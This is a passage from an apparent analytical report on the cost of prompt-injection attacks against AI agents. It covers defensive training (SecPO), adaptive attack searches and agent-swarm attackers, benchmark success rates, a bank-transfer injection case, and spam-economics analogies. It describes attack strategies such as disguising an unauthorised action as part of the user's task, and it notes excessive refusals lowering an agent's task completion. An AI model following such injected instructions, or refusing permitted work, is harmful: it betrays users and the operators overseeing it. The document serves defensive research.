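Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race to find a flaw in an AI system. The defender chooses how quickly to discover flaws and how quickly to repair any that an attacker exploits first. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching, and earns money from a flaw until the defender repairs it. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all when

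discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per day × search productivity) ÷ cost of search effort

Faster discovery by defenders makes the attacker less likely to win the race, and faster repair shortens the time the attacker can profit from winning. Doubling both speeds cuts the return on the attacker's first unit of effort to a quarter. Each further unit adds less than the one before, so if the first is not worth its cost, no later unit is either. In the paper's illustrative example, the left side starts at 1 and must reach 4.

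A faster repair reduces the attacker's profit by lowering N, the number of agents reached. If 50 agents a day load the licence page, the attacker needs 12 days to break even. If the AI company fixes the weakness after a week, the attacker has reached 350 agents and lost $59.

Stopping the attacker completely may cost the defender more than it saves. For one set of prices in the same example, the defender does best by improving both discovery and repair but still leaving the attacker a one-in-three chance of success, down from one in two. The threshold also assumes that the attacker can see how good the defence is and that repairs work and last. An attacker who underestimates the defence will search anyway. A repair that blocks one wording of an injection but not its paraphrases leaves the flaw open.

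Bono finds that spending on defence can raise the attacker's return on the next dollar spent on AI, even though the attack as a whole becomes less profitable. In this model, neither side has to move first. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also wears down the defender's protection, for example by learning to evade a detector. This second effect is worth more against a well-defended target than against an undefended one, which has no protection to wear down. As defences improve, the attacker may therefore spend more on AI at first, and cut back only once the defences are strong enough.

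This result depends on the assumption that AI erodes any protection the defender deploys. That is plausible for a hardened model, which an attacker can probe with thousands of variations. It is less plausible for a compulsory two-day delay on transfers, because the delay applies however clever the injection is.

*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) models attackers with different skills and costs in mobile networks, but its reasoning is general. A defence that lowers the return on known methods makes some attackers quit and attracts no new ones. In an illustration with ten types of attacker, four could profit when detection was weak and none when it was strong. Meanwhile, the amount an attacker would pay for a new method rather than keep using the old ones rose by 36%.

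In the licence example, the existing attack earns $2,450. Suppose a new method would earn $4,000. Switching would gain the attacker $1,550, so the new method is worth developing only if it costs less than that. If banks then make the existing attack worthless, the attacker would pay up to $4,000 to develop the new one, even though it earns no more than before. Once the existing attack loses money, further measures against it do not increase the gain from switching.

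Varshney and Wu assume that the types of attacker stay fixed and that the defence doesn't change the new method's payoff. They present the result as a comparison of two situations, not a forecast. A measure that also reduced the income from methods nobody has invented yet would weaken the incentive to look for them. Better control of cash-out might do this.

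## What model hardening costs the attacker

In the profit equation, model hardening lowers p, the chance that the attack succeeds on a given page load. It also raises F, the fixed cost, because an attacker whose old wording stops working must pay to find a new one. Laboratory tests usually measure how many tasks an attacker can break within a fixed number of attempts, and sometimes the cost of finding wording that works. The attacker's income also depends on how often successful wording also works on other people's agents, which fewer tests measure.

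### How a model learns to resist injections

Most AI companies keep the details of their training private. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete method with its code and measures what it cost to attack the resulting model.

The researchers build each training example from an ordinary request that comes with a document, such as a question about an article. They insert an unrelated instruction into the document and prepare two answers. The good answer is the one the original model gives before the insertion, and the bad answer follows the inserted instruction. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely.

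If the instructions inserted during training all follow a few templates, the model may learn to resist little else. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, trains this way. After this training, the open model Qwen3.6-27B obeyed fixed injections in 2.9% of a set of simple tasks, but an attacker with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded on 93.7% of them.

Chen and colleagues therefore use adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to resist the attacks that come closest to working. For each example, the process runs as follows:

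1. An attacking model writes eight versions of the inserted instruction.
2. The model in training responds to each version.
3. A judging model scores each response from 1 to 10 by how far it follows the instruction, and suggests improvements.
4. The attacking model uses the scores and suggestions to write eight new versions.
5. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the highest-scoring version goes into the training example.

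The researchers then update the model and attack the updated version, so the search must find wordings that the model has not yet learned to resist. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

They also changed the quantity that training tries to reduce, known as the loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(good | injected) ÷ π₀(good | clean)) − log(π(bad | injected) ÷ π₀(bad | clean))])

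Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. "Injected" and "clean" refer to the document each model receives. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the original. Meta-SecAlign's loss has "injected" in all four places. This ties the new model to the original's behavior under attack, which training is supposed to change. Putting "clean" in the two denominators instead pulls the model towards answering as if the injection were absent.

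On the simple tasks, training against stronger attacks cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against Qwen from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it further to 13.3%.

### How an attacker searches for a way round

Attacking a finished model involves a similar loop. Chen and colleagues tested theirs with a genetic search, which tries several attack wordings on the target, keeps those that come closest to working, and has a language model write new ones based on them. The search also keeps an archive of wordings that differ in length and vocabulary, so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It stops at the first success or after 800 attempts.

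The search comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Most had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks adapted to each defence raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

Some models have since become much harder to break with this search. In results that Chen and colleagues compiled, it broke GPT-5.2 on 86% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 11.3%, with up to 800 attempts per task. Part of the difference may come from the settings, which let GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.2 reason before acting. Progress has been uneven, as the same search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90% of tasks.

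Attackers have improved too. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single attacking model with 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 wordings, read its teammates' notes and see the best results from every team. Each team starts with a strategy from a library of earlier successes.

In their 100 test scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a chemistry tutor. To pass, a model has to notice that the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it, because recognising danger isn't enough when the action is harmless. The fake $3 licence page poses the same problem.

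Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack. When another copy of Argon ran the attack, the target resisted it in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. The researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted in only 1% of scenarios after 320 attempts.

The choice of attacking model also mattered. When the three open models attacked Argon, they failed in at least 96% of scenarios after 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help build such attacks, while recent Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models do not. Criminals may therefore have to use models that rarely beat the best targets. The defenders' advantage will shrink if open models catch up or if criminals find ways around the refusals.

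### The price of a successful attack

Chen and colleagues measured attack costs on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, messages and travel bookings. The attacker could make up to 800 attempts per task.

| Target | Tasks broken, of 80 | Mean attempts per success | Mean cost per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no hardening | 65 | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
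| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 |

Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO, down from 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The mean cost of a success was almost six times that for Meta-SecAlign and about forty times that for the unhardened model. These figures are imprecise because only seven attacks on SecPO succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%.

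The costs leave out failed searches. At the average price per attempt, a full search against SecPO costs about $120, and 73 of the 80 searches failed. Including those failures raises the cost to roughly $1,300 per success. An attacker who stopped every search at $13.20, the median cost of a success, would have found four of the seven successful attacks for about $260 each. Both estimates assume that every attempt costs the same.

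Suppose the seller of the $3 licence has to pay $260 for a new wording. At 26 cents of profit per load, the seller needs another 1,000 loads to break even. But at 10,000 loads the seller would pay up to $2,450 to restore p to its old value, so the search is still worth paying for. Searches are also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and can run full searches on all 80 tasks for under $200. If it found the same seven attacks, each would cost less than $29.

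Hardening hurts the attacker more by lowering p, because a tenfold cut in p would make the $3 attack lose money at any volume. SecPO's tenfold cut is in the share of tasks that a long search can break. This is not quite the same as a cut in p, which depends on what happens after a search succeeds.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's effort in attempts rather than dollars. It trains a small model to write injections, rewarding it when one works. Almost every injection fails against a strong defence, so the model has few successes to learn from. PISmith therefore gives extra weight to those successes and encourages the model to keep trying different wordings. Training took 15,000 attempts (15 on each of 100 examples, repeated ten times). The trained model then made ten attempts on each of 1,700 new cases, bringing the total for training and testing to 32,000.

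PAIR, which searched afresh for each case, needed about 44 attempts per case, or 74,460 in all. Training is therefore cheaper for an attacker with more than about 440 cases. Against a smaller model hardened with Meta-SecAlign, a single PISmith attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, while PAIR's searches succeeded in 16% of cases. In the profit equation, PISmith raises F but makes later attacks cheaper and more reliable.

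Better hardening makes this investment much less attractive. Chen and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen. With ten attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 94.0% of cases against the Meta-SecAlign version and 1.8% against the SecPO version. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that PISmith and a similar method found no successful attacks against frontier models, so the attacking model had nothing to learn from. More varied training can still help against weaker targets. On AgentDojo, it raised PISmith's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%.

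Chen and colleagues examined attacks that still beat SecPO, including all seven successes on AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP, a larger benchmark on which the attack success rate was 7.6%. The attackers often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, according to a project's instructions, its tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program with weak security. The agent did so and also completed the user's task. It carried out both the attacker's task and the user's in 75 of the 140 DTaP cases. The fake licence page uses the same approach.

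### Results for the companies' own models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, shows how much the number of attempts matters. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

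If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten attempts. The actual success rate rises much more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to break and others resist hundreds of attempts. An attacker who can choose the scenario, as someone writing a web page often can, would look for the easy ones.

Later Claude models resisted attacks better in coding tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the June system card's attack success rates with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, which were 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1. Coding results may be a poor guide to how well shopping agents resist attacks, given how differently Opus 4.6 performed in the two settings.

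Public competitions test models against people with more varied ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about once every 31 attempts.

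Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the competition ended, so attackers had not run out of ideas. They had an advantage over most criminals because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they needed it to take.

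Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Kurakin and colleagues note that by autumn, attacks collected in the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But their own agent teams, which searched for new attacks, still broke Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios.

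| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan competition | About 12,000 in total | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo | 800 per task | 11.3% of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Harmless goals, outside defences off | 150 per scenario | 13% of scenarios |
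| Gemini 4 Argon | Harmless goals, outside defences off | 320 per scenario | 34% of scenarios |

The table can't be used to rank the companies, because the tests differ in tasks, attackers and definitions of success. OpenAI's 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 is not comparable either, since it covers only direct attacks.

Resistance to hijacking can also make an agent less useful. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.2% against Claude Opus 5 on DTaP, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5. But on a separate benchmark of harmless tasks where the agent must act on what it finds, Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Excessive refusals explained much of the gap. Qwen hardened with SecPO completed as many of these tasks as the unhardened Qwen.

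### Finding one bypass and using it on everyone

Millions of people may use agents built on the same model, so an attacker can pay for one search for a bypass and spread the cost over all of them. A $260 search adds $2.60 per page load if 100 agents visit, but less than 3 cents if 10,000 do. If bypasses work this way in practice, hardening adds little to a bulk attacker's cost per load.

The competition provides some evidence for this objection. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, all by presenting the agent's situation as a simulation. Kurakin and colleagues also found that reuse helps automated attackers. Argon's agent teams attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty library of strategies. When the library stayed empty, the model had still not been hijacked after 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When the teams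 could add each success to the library and use it in later scenarios, that share fell to 5%.

Attacks can also carry over from one model to another, mostly from strong models to weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the strongest model may be able to reuse the attack on many weaker ones at no extra cost. An attack developed on a weak model costs less but will fail against agents that run the strongest models.

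Attackers can reuse an attack only for a limited time, however, because companies replace and retrain their models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried to reproduce four well-known attacks on newer models, and none of the 40 attempts worked, although some of these attacks had once succeeded more than half the time. Defenders can reuse attacks too. The injections that Chen and colleagues found while training Llama also hardened the larger Qwen model, without a new search.

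The more traffic an attacker gets, the more likely they are to recover the cost of a search before a patch arrives. If each load earns 26 cents, a $260 search pays for itself in 20 days at 50 loads a day, or in about five hours at 5,000. Heavy use also gives the AI company more chances to notice the attack.

The attacker also can't be sure which model will visit the page. Suppose a wording works half the time on one model and never on any other. If one visiting agent in ten runs that model, p is 0.05 and each load earns 2 cents on average after the 10-cent cost of exposure. The attacker then needs 7,500 loads to recover the $150 spent on the tool. If only one agent in twenty runs the model, each load loses money on average. An attacker could put several wordings on the page, as in the glasses advert, but this gives the agent and any filter more to detect.

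The attacker's uncertainty about the user's task is less of a protection. Attackers in these tests usually know the task, whereas most web pages will receive agents with many different tasks. But a page can attract agents with a particular kind of task. Most agents that open the documentation for a fake software package are probably trying to install or fix it, so the attacker can write the injection for those tasks.

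The objection is therefore strongest when a wording works on several popular models and goes unnoticed for weeks. The search then costs almost nothing per victim, so hardening has to stop the attack through its effect on p. It does this best when models differ and companies patch quickly, because a bypass then reaches fewer agents before it stops working.

### Attacks with no payment to stop

Hardening a model to ignore injections works whatever the attacker's motive, so it also protects against attacks that payment measures can't stop. In one competition scenario, the injection makes an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In others, it makes a coding agent add a backdoor to the software it is repairing. A rival or a disgruntled former employee might want either result even if it earned them nothing.

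Hardening can also prevent data theft before the data leaves the user's account. In one DTaP case, a user asks an agent to find reviews of a phone screen protector, and injected instructions in three places tell it to email the user's address to a stranger. The Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen sent the address, which no later measure could have made private again. The SecPO version returned only the reviews.

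The protection may extend to kinds of injection that the training left out. Chen and colleagues trained only on text but also tested instructions written on images, with up to 1,600 attempts per attack. These attacks succeeded 77–100% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version and never against the SecPO version.

An attacker who wants revenge may keep paying for new searches long after a thief would have given up, so higher costs are a less reliable deterrent against revenge. Hardening protects the user in this case mainly by lowering the chance that any given attempt works.

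## Raising the cost of reaching and testing agents

An attacker needs access to models to test wordings, and then has to put one that works in front of agents. This can take a domain name, hosting, accounts on the sites where the text will appear, and either a high search ranking or a spot in someone else's content. Defenders can try to make any of these more expensive, which raises F or c in the profit equation.

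### What the attacker has to buy

The best available prices come from markets that serve phishing and spam. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, compares what phishers and honest buyers paid for them in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to receive the text message that verifies a new account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* gives asking prices for ready-made accounts, and F5, another security company, gives them for the labour of solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

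| What the attacker needs | Price | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | $4.71 on average for phishing domains, $8.62 for honest ones (ICANN) | A free subdomain or a hacked site |
| A place in search results | £5 to €300 for a Google Ads account, plus the adverts (DomainTools) | A page filled with search terms |
| A verified account on a platform | On average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan (University of Cambridge) | A platform that does not check phone numbers |
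| Comments under someone else's post | About €10 for 200 (University of Cambridge) | Writing them with a language model |
| CAPTCHAs solved by people | $1 to $5 per 1,000 (F5) | A site without CAPTCHAs |

One domain, ten American phone verifications and 200 comments cost less than $20. The seller of the $3 licence would recover that in under 80 page loads, so adding a few dollars to these prices would not make the attack unprofitable. A charge on every message or page load could cut further into the attacker's profit, and researchers spent years trying to design such a charge for email.

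### Charging for email in computation

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before a mail server accepts each email. The puzzle is slow to solve and quick to check. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would barely notice the delay, but a spammer who sends millions would run out of computing time.

*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) describes the best-known version, hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits of fixed length. The computer keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero required doubles the expected number of tries, while the recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer. The sender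 can't reuse an answer for someone else, because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle.

To decide how hard the puzzle should be, Laurie and Clayton first considered spammers who buy their own computers. They assumed that a computer costs $1 a day to run and that the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and could do so again if they advertised goods with high profit margins. At that price, a spammer must send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to hold the spammer to that number.

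They then considered spammers who hijack other people's computers and solve the puzzles in the background. With a million such machines, the electricity and hardware cost the spammer nothing, so only the number of machines limits the spam. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, which was then 25 billion messages a day, the puzzles must limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle must take 346 seconds to solve.

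The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, leaving out mailing lists. Laurie and Clayton compared their limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Room above average legitimate use | 8 times | 4 times |
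| Customers who exceed that room in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who exceed the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The room in the first column is 8 times rather than 33 because a spammer would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times as fast as an ordinary user's. The hourly figures are worse than the daily ones because a spammer's machine works all night, while many people turn theirs on just before writing an email. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest use and abuse. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

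Adam Back, who invented hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored systems that require proof of work only for the first message between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might well change the numbers but would bring many complications.

### Does the argument carry over to web pages?

An agent could refuse to read a page until the site's server had solved a puzzle. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day per machine, a 43-second puzzle costs about 0.05 cents, half of what a spammer earning 0.1 cents per email makes from each one. The $3 licence page in the earlier example earns 36 cents per load, so the puzzle would have to take 8.6 hours to wipe out its revenue. If model hardening had already cut p from 0.15 to 0.01, the page would earn 2.4 cents per load and the puzzle would still have to take 35 minutes, which is too long for a shopper's agent to wait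 for a price.

The burden would also fall on the wrong sites, because the busiest sites are mostly legitimate. A shop that served a million agent loads a day would need 500 machines to solve 43-second puzzles, while an attacker with 10,000 loads a day would need five. With email, the burden would at least have been heavier for spammers, who sent far more than honest senders.

Charging each site once, when agents first visit it, avoids this problem and resembles Back's charge for introductions. But an attacker who expects 10,000 loads would earn $2,450 before the fee, so any fee below that would leave the attack profitable. Few new shops could pay that much. A refundable deposit would be fairer to them, though somebody would have to decide which sites lose theirs.

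The objection about stolen machines applies here almost unchanged, with hacked websites in place of hijacked computers. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of over 1.1 million domains that appeared on blocklists in a year. Criminals had registered 725,000 of them, and the remaining third had other owners. An attacker who breaks into an established site, or posts a listing on one, uses a site that somebody else has already paid for.

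### What happened when platforms raised the price of accounts

Posting on someone else's site usually takes an account, and merchants have sold fraudulent ones. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. The median price was 4 cents, and merchants filled 70% of orders within a day.

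Twitter's barriers raised the price of accounts. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without one. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the merchants' attempts to register failed, but the merchants kept trying.

With Twitter's help, the researchers then identified several million accounts that these merchants had created, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the merchants' stock. The researchers immediately ordered more accounts and received 14,067, of which Twitter had already suspended 90%. Of the 6,879 they bought two weeks later, Twitter had already suspended 54%. The merchants never noticeably raised their prices.

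The stable price is a little misleading, since a spammer needs accounts that work. If nine in ten accounts don't work when delivered, a working one costs 40 cents instead of 4. If 54% don't work, it costs about 9 cents. So unless the merchant replaced the dead accounts, the purge briefly raised the real price tenfold, and two weeks later it was still about double. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter would have to detect fraud at registration, because merchants could otherwise keep rebuilding their stock.

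Phone verification is a stronger barrier, but merchants found a way round it too. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked Google accounts that sold for $85 to $500 per thousand. The price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30–40% over eight months, and the researchers traced this to free internet phone numbers. A merchant could solve one CAPTCHA to get a number, use it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and register five Google accounts with each, for a total of 25 "phone-verified" accounts.

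Google blocked the numbers that merchants obtained this way. It also allowed only one account per number for other internet numbers and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices then returned to their old level. This is one of the few clear cases of a platform's rules raising what criminals paid, although the rules only restored a barrier that had stopped working.

The Cambridge index suggests that expensive SIM cards and photo ID checks keep account prices high, as in Japan and Australia. But an attacker can register a Facebook account in Russia for a few cents and use it to reach people anywhere. In the Cambridge data, prices rose before elections on Telegram and WhatsApp, where a visible phone number ties the account to a country, and no such link appeared on Facebook or Instagram. A marketplace that accepts phone numbers from every country therefore raises an attacker's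 costs only by the price of a number in the cheapest country.

### Domain prices and search rankings

In December 2009, the registry for China's .cn domains raised the lowest price from about 15 cents to $10 and began requiring buyers to submit paper documents. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, found that spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once and moved to Russia's .ru. They kept using .cn domains in their emails for another six weeks, apparently using ones they had already registered. The total volume of spam did not change.

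This displacement affects how to read the newer and larger study by Nosyk and colleagues, which compared 28,000 phishing domains across registrars, the companies that sell domains. It found 401% more malicious registrations where customers could register domains or create accounts through software. Free services such as hosting were associated with 88% more, and restrictions on who may register with 63% fewer. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports 6.6% more malicious domains for a registration price $1 lower, and 49% more for an extra dollar of discount.

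These differences between sellers show where phishers prefer to buy domains. A registrar that ends its discounts may send them to a competitor, as China's registry did. Common rules for all registrars might reduce phishing overall, but this study can't show by how much. The licence seller would also earn back the price of a $10 domain in just 39 loads.

Nosyk and colleagues found that the speed of takedowns made little difference, probably because a phishing site can collect valuable passwords quickly. Speed may matter more against injections that depend on agents arriving from a search engine. A search engine that demoted the licence page from 50 loads a day to 5 would lengthen the time to break even from 12 days to almost four months, without needing help from the registrar or the site's host. Demotion would do little against an injection in a busy marketplace, where thousands of agents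 arrive for other reasons.

### Reputation rules for agents

An AI company could tell its agents to avoid young or unknown sites. Email filters had success with a similar idea. CircleID describes a proposal by Debin Liu and Jean Camp to make the puzzle a sender must solve depend on the sender's reputation. The proposal rested on the observation that a computer sending email for the first time had a more than 95% chance of sending spam.

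Most new websites are legitimate. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counts nearly 85 million new domains under generic endings such as .com in 2025. By mid-May 2026, blocklists contained 10% of them, and Interisle projects that the true malicious share may be closer to 20%. A rule that agents avoid all domains registered that year would therefore exclude between four and nine harmless domains for every malicious one. Many of the harmless ones may never host a working site, but a new shop would go a year without customers who use agents.

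Attackers can also wait. The Twitter merchants held accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them and advertised "pre-aged" accounts as a premium product. An attacker could register a domain, fill it with harmless pages and add the injection a year later, when the newest models are known.

A domain-age rule works better with a fast blocklist, because the attacker then loses an aged domain each time a page is caught. Suppose a blocklist catches the licence page after two days, or 100 loads. By then the page has earned $26 after the cost of exposure. A fresh domain costs $4.71, which leaves the seller about $21, so the eighth domain recovers the price of the $150 tool. If an aged domain cost more than $26, the seller would lose money on every one.

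That calculation assumes that every AI company uses the blocklist. Liu and colleagues point out that a blocklist protects only its subscribers, so a page that one company's agents avoid can keep making money from another's. Sharing the list would let one detection protect every company, and Bono thinks organisations neglect this kind of spending. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one company listed a small shop by error, the shop would lose its agent customers everywhere at once and would need a quick way to appeal. Whoever maintains the list must also look like a real agent when visiting sites, or they will miss sites that show their injections only to agents.

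A milder rule would let agents read new sites but require the user's approval before they pay or send anything there. Buying from the new shop would then be less convenient, but the shop wouldn't lose all its agent customers. This seems the best option for sites because misjudging a site's honesty does little harm.

None of these rules helps much when the injection is in a review or listing on a well-known site, because the text inherits the site's reputation. The agent would need to know how old and how trusted the author's account is. Platforms have that information, but the attacker's cost depends on how well they police accounts. In the Cambridge index, the average price of an account verification is 12 cents for Amazon and 8 cents for Shopify.

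### An injection in a bank transfer

Some text reaches an agent without a website. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security company, Blue41, at a digital bank with over 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote an injection in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's request to log in again. The message could include details of real transactions. The bank already had filters, but they missed the injection because it looked like ordinary transaction data.

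The attacker in this test needs no domain, hosting or search ranking, and reaches a chosen person for 2 cents. A rule about site reputation would never apply, because the text arrives in the bank's own records. A higher minimum transfer would hardly help, since an attacker who steals one bank login could afford much more than 2 cents per customer.

The attacker needs more than the money for the transfer, however. Opening a bank account usually requires proof of identity, and each transfer leaves a record of its source. Someone sending thousands would need stolen or borrowed accounts. Bunq and Blue41 have since fixed the flaw. The remedies they discussed included keeping transaction descriptions from the assistant when it doesn't need them and restricting the links it can show. These cause honest customers little trouble and, unlike a price, also work against an attacker who wants to reach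 only one person.

### Limits on repeated testing

Finding a wording that works takes many attempts, which the company that runs the model can watch for. Chen and colleagues' attackers succeeded seven times in roughly 60,000 attempts against the model hardened with SecPO, or about once every 8,600 attempts.

Suppose a company offered this model only through its own service and closed any account after ten suspicious attempts. The attacker would need 860 accounts per success. Verifying them by phone would add about $220 at the American price of 26 cents each. At the Japanese price it would add over $4,200, more than the $2,450 that a working wording is worth to the licence seller at 10,000 loads. A limit on attempts therefore deters attackers only if the identity check is expensive enough to pass. Catching an attacker within ten attempts is also optimistic, because the best injections look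 like ordinary web pages and an attacker can mix them with harmless ones.

Account limits can't be imposed on open models, because attackers run those on their own computers. Attack wordings developed on weak models tend to fail on the strongest ones, so limits are most useful to companies whose closed models are much stronger than the open ones. An attacker can also test on the public's agents by publishing several versions of a page and seeing which brings in money. This avoids the account limits, but it is slow and lets defenders see the attack before it is ready.

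Limits would affect new websites only if their owners test agents on their own pages, which shops may increasingly want to do. They would also affect security researchers, whose attacks companies use to train and check their models. A company could exempt researchers who register, but this would cause some delay, and the company would have to decide who qualifies.

### Automation and the barriers that remain

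Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, argued that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a price attackers must pay, and that it works if the price exceeds the value of what it protects. The price of having people solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs had fallen from about $10 in 2006 to as little as $1. Software had not taken over the market, because a solver that cost $10,000 to write had to give 20 million correct answers before it was cheaper than workers at 50 cents per 1,000, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

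AI is weakening this advantage. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built a solver from a fast image detector and a slower, more general model. When they altered the images to defeat the detector, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The general model could still read the images, and training the detector on its answers brought accuracy back to 65%. The solver recovered after every monthly change in a simulated year.

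Some AI solvers still cost more than people. Salman and Bicakci list two earlier systems, built on commercial models, at $2.40 to $13 per 100 puzzles, which is at least several times the price F5 reports for human labour. Their own solver runs on the attacker's hardware and has no fee per puzzle. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that AI solved many types of puzzle for less than 10 cents per success, while six hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Websites could switch to the hard types, but attackers can still pay people to solve those.

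Since human solvers already charge a fraction of a cent, even free AI solvers would save the licence seller almost nothing. Automation probably matters more for work that used to need skill, such as writing documentation for a fake package or revising an injection hundreds of times. Defenders can't do much to keep that work expensive.

Defenders have more control over things that a model can't generate, such as a SIM card bought with photo ID, a bank account in a real name, or a domain with a year of honest use. Criminals can steal or rent all of these, as spammers did with computers, but the supply is limited, and they have to replace each one that defenders shut down.

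## Closing merchant accounts: the evidence from spam and DDoS-for-hire

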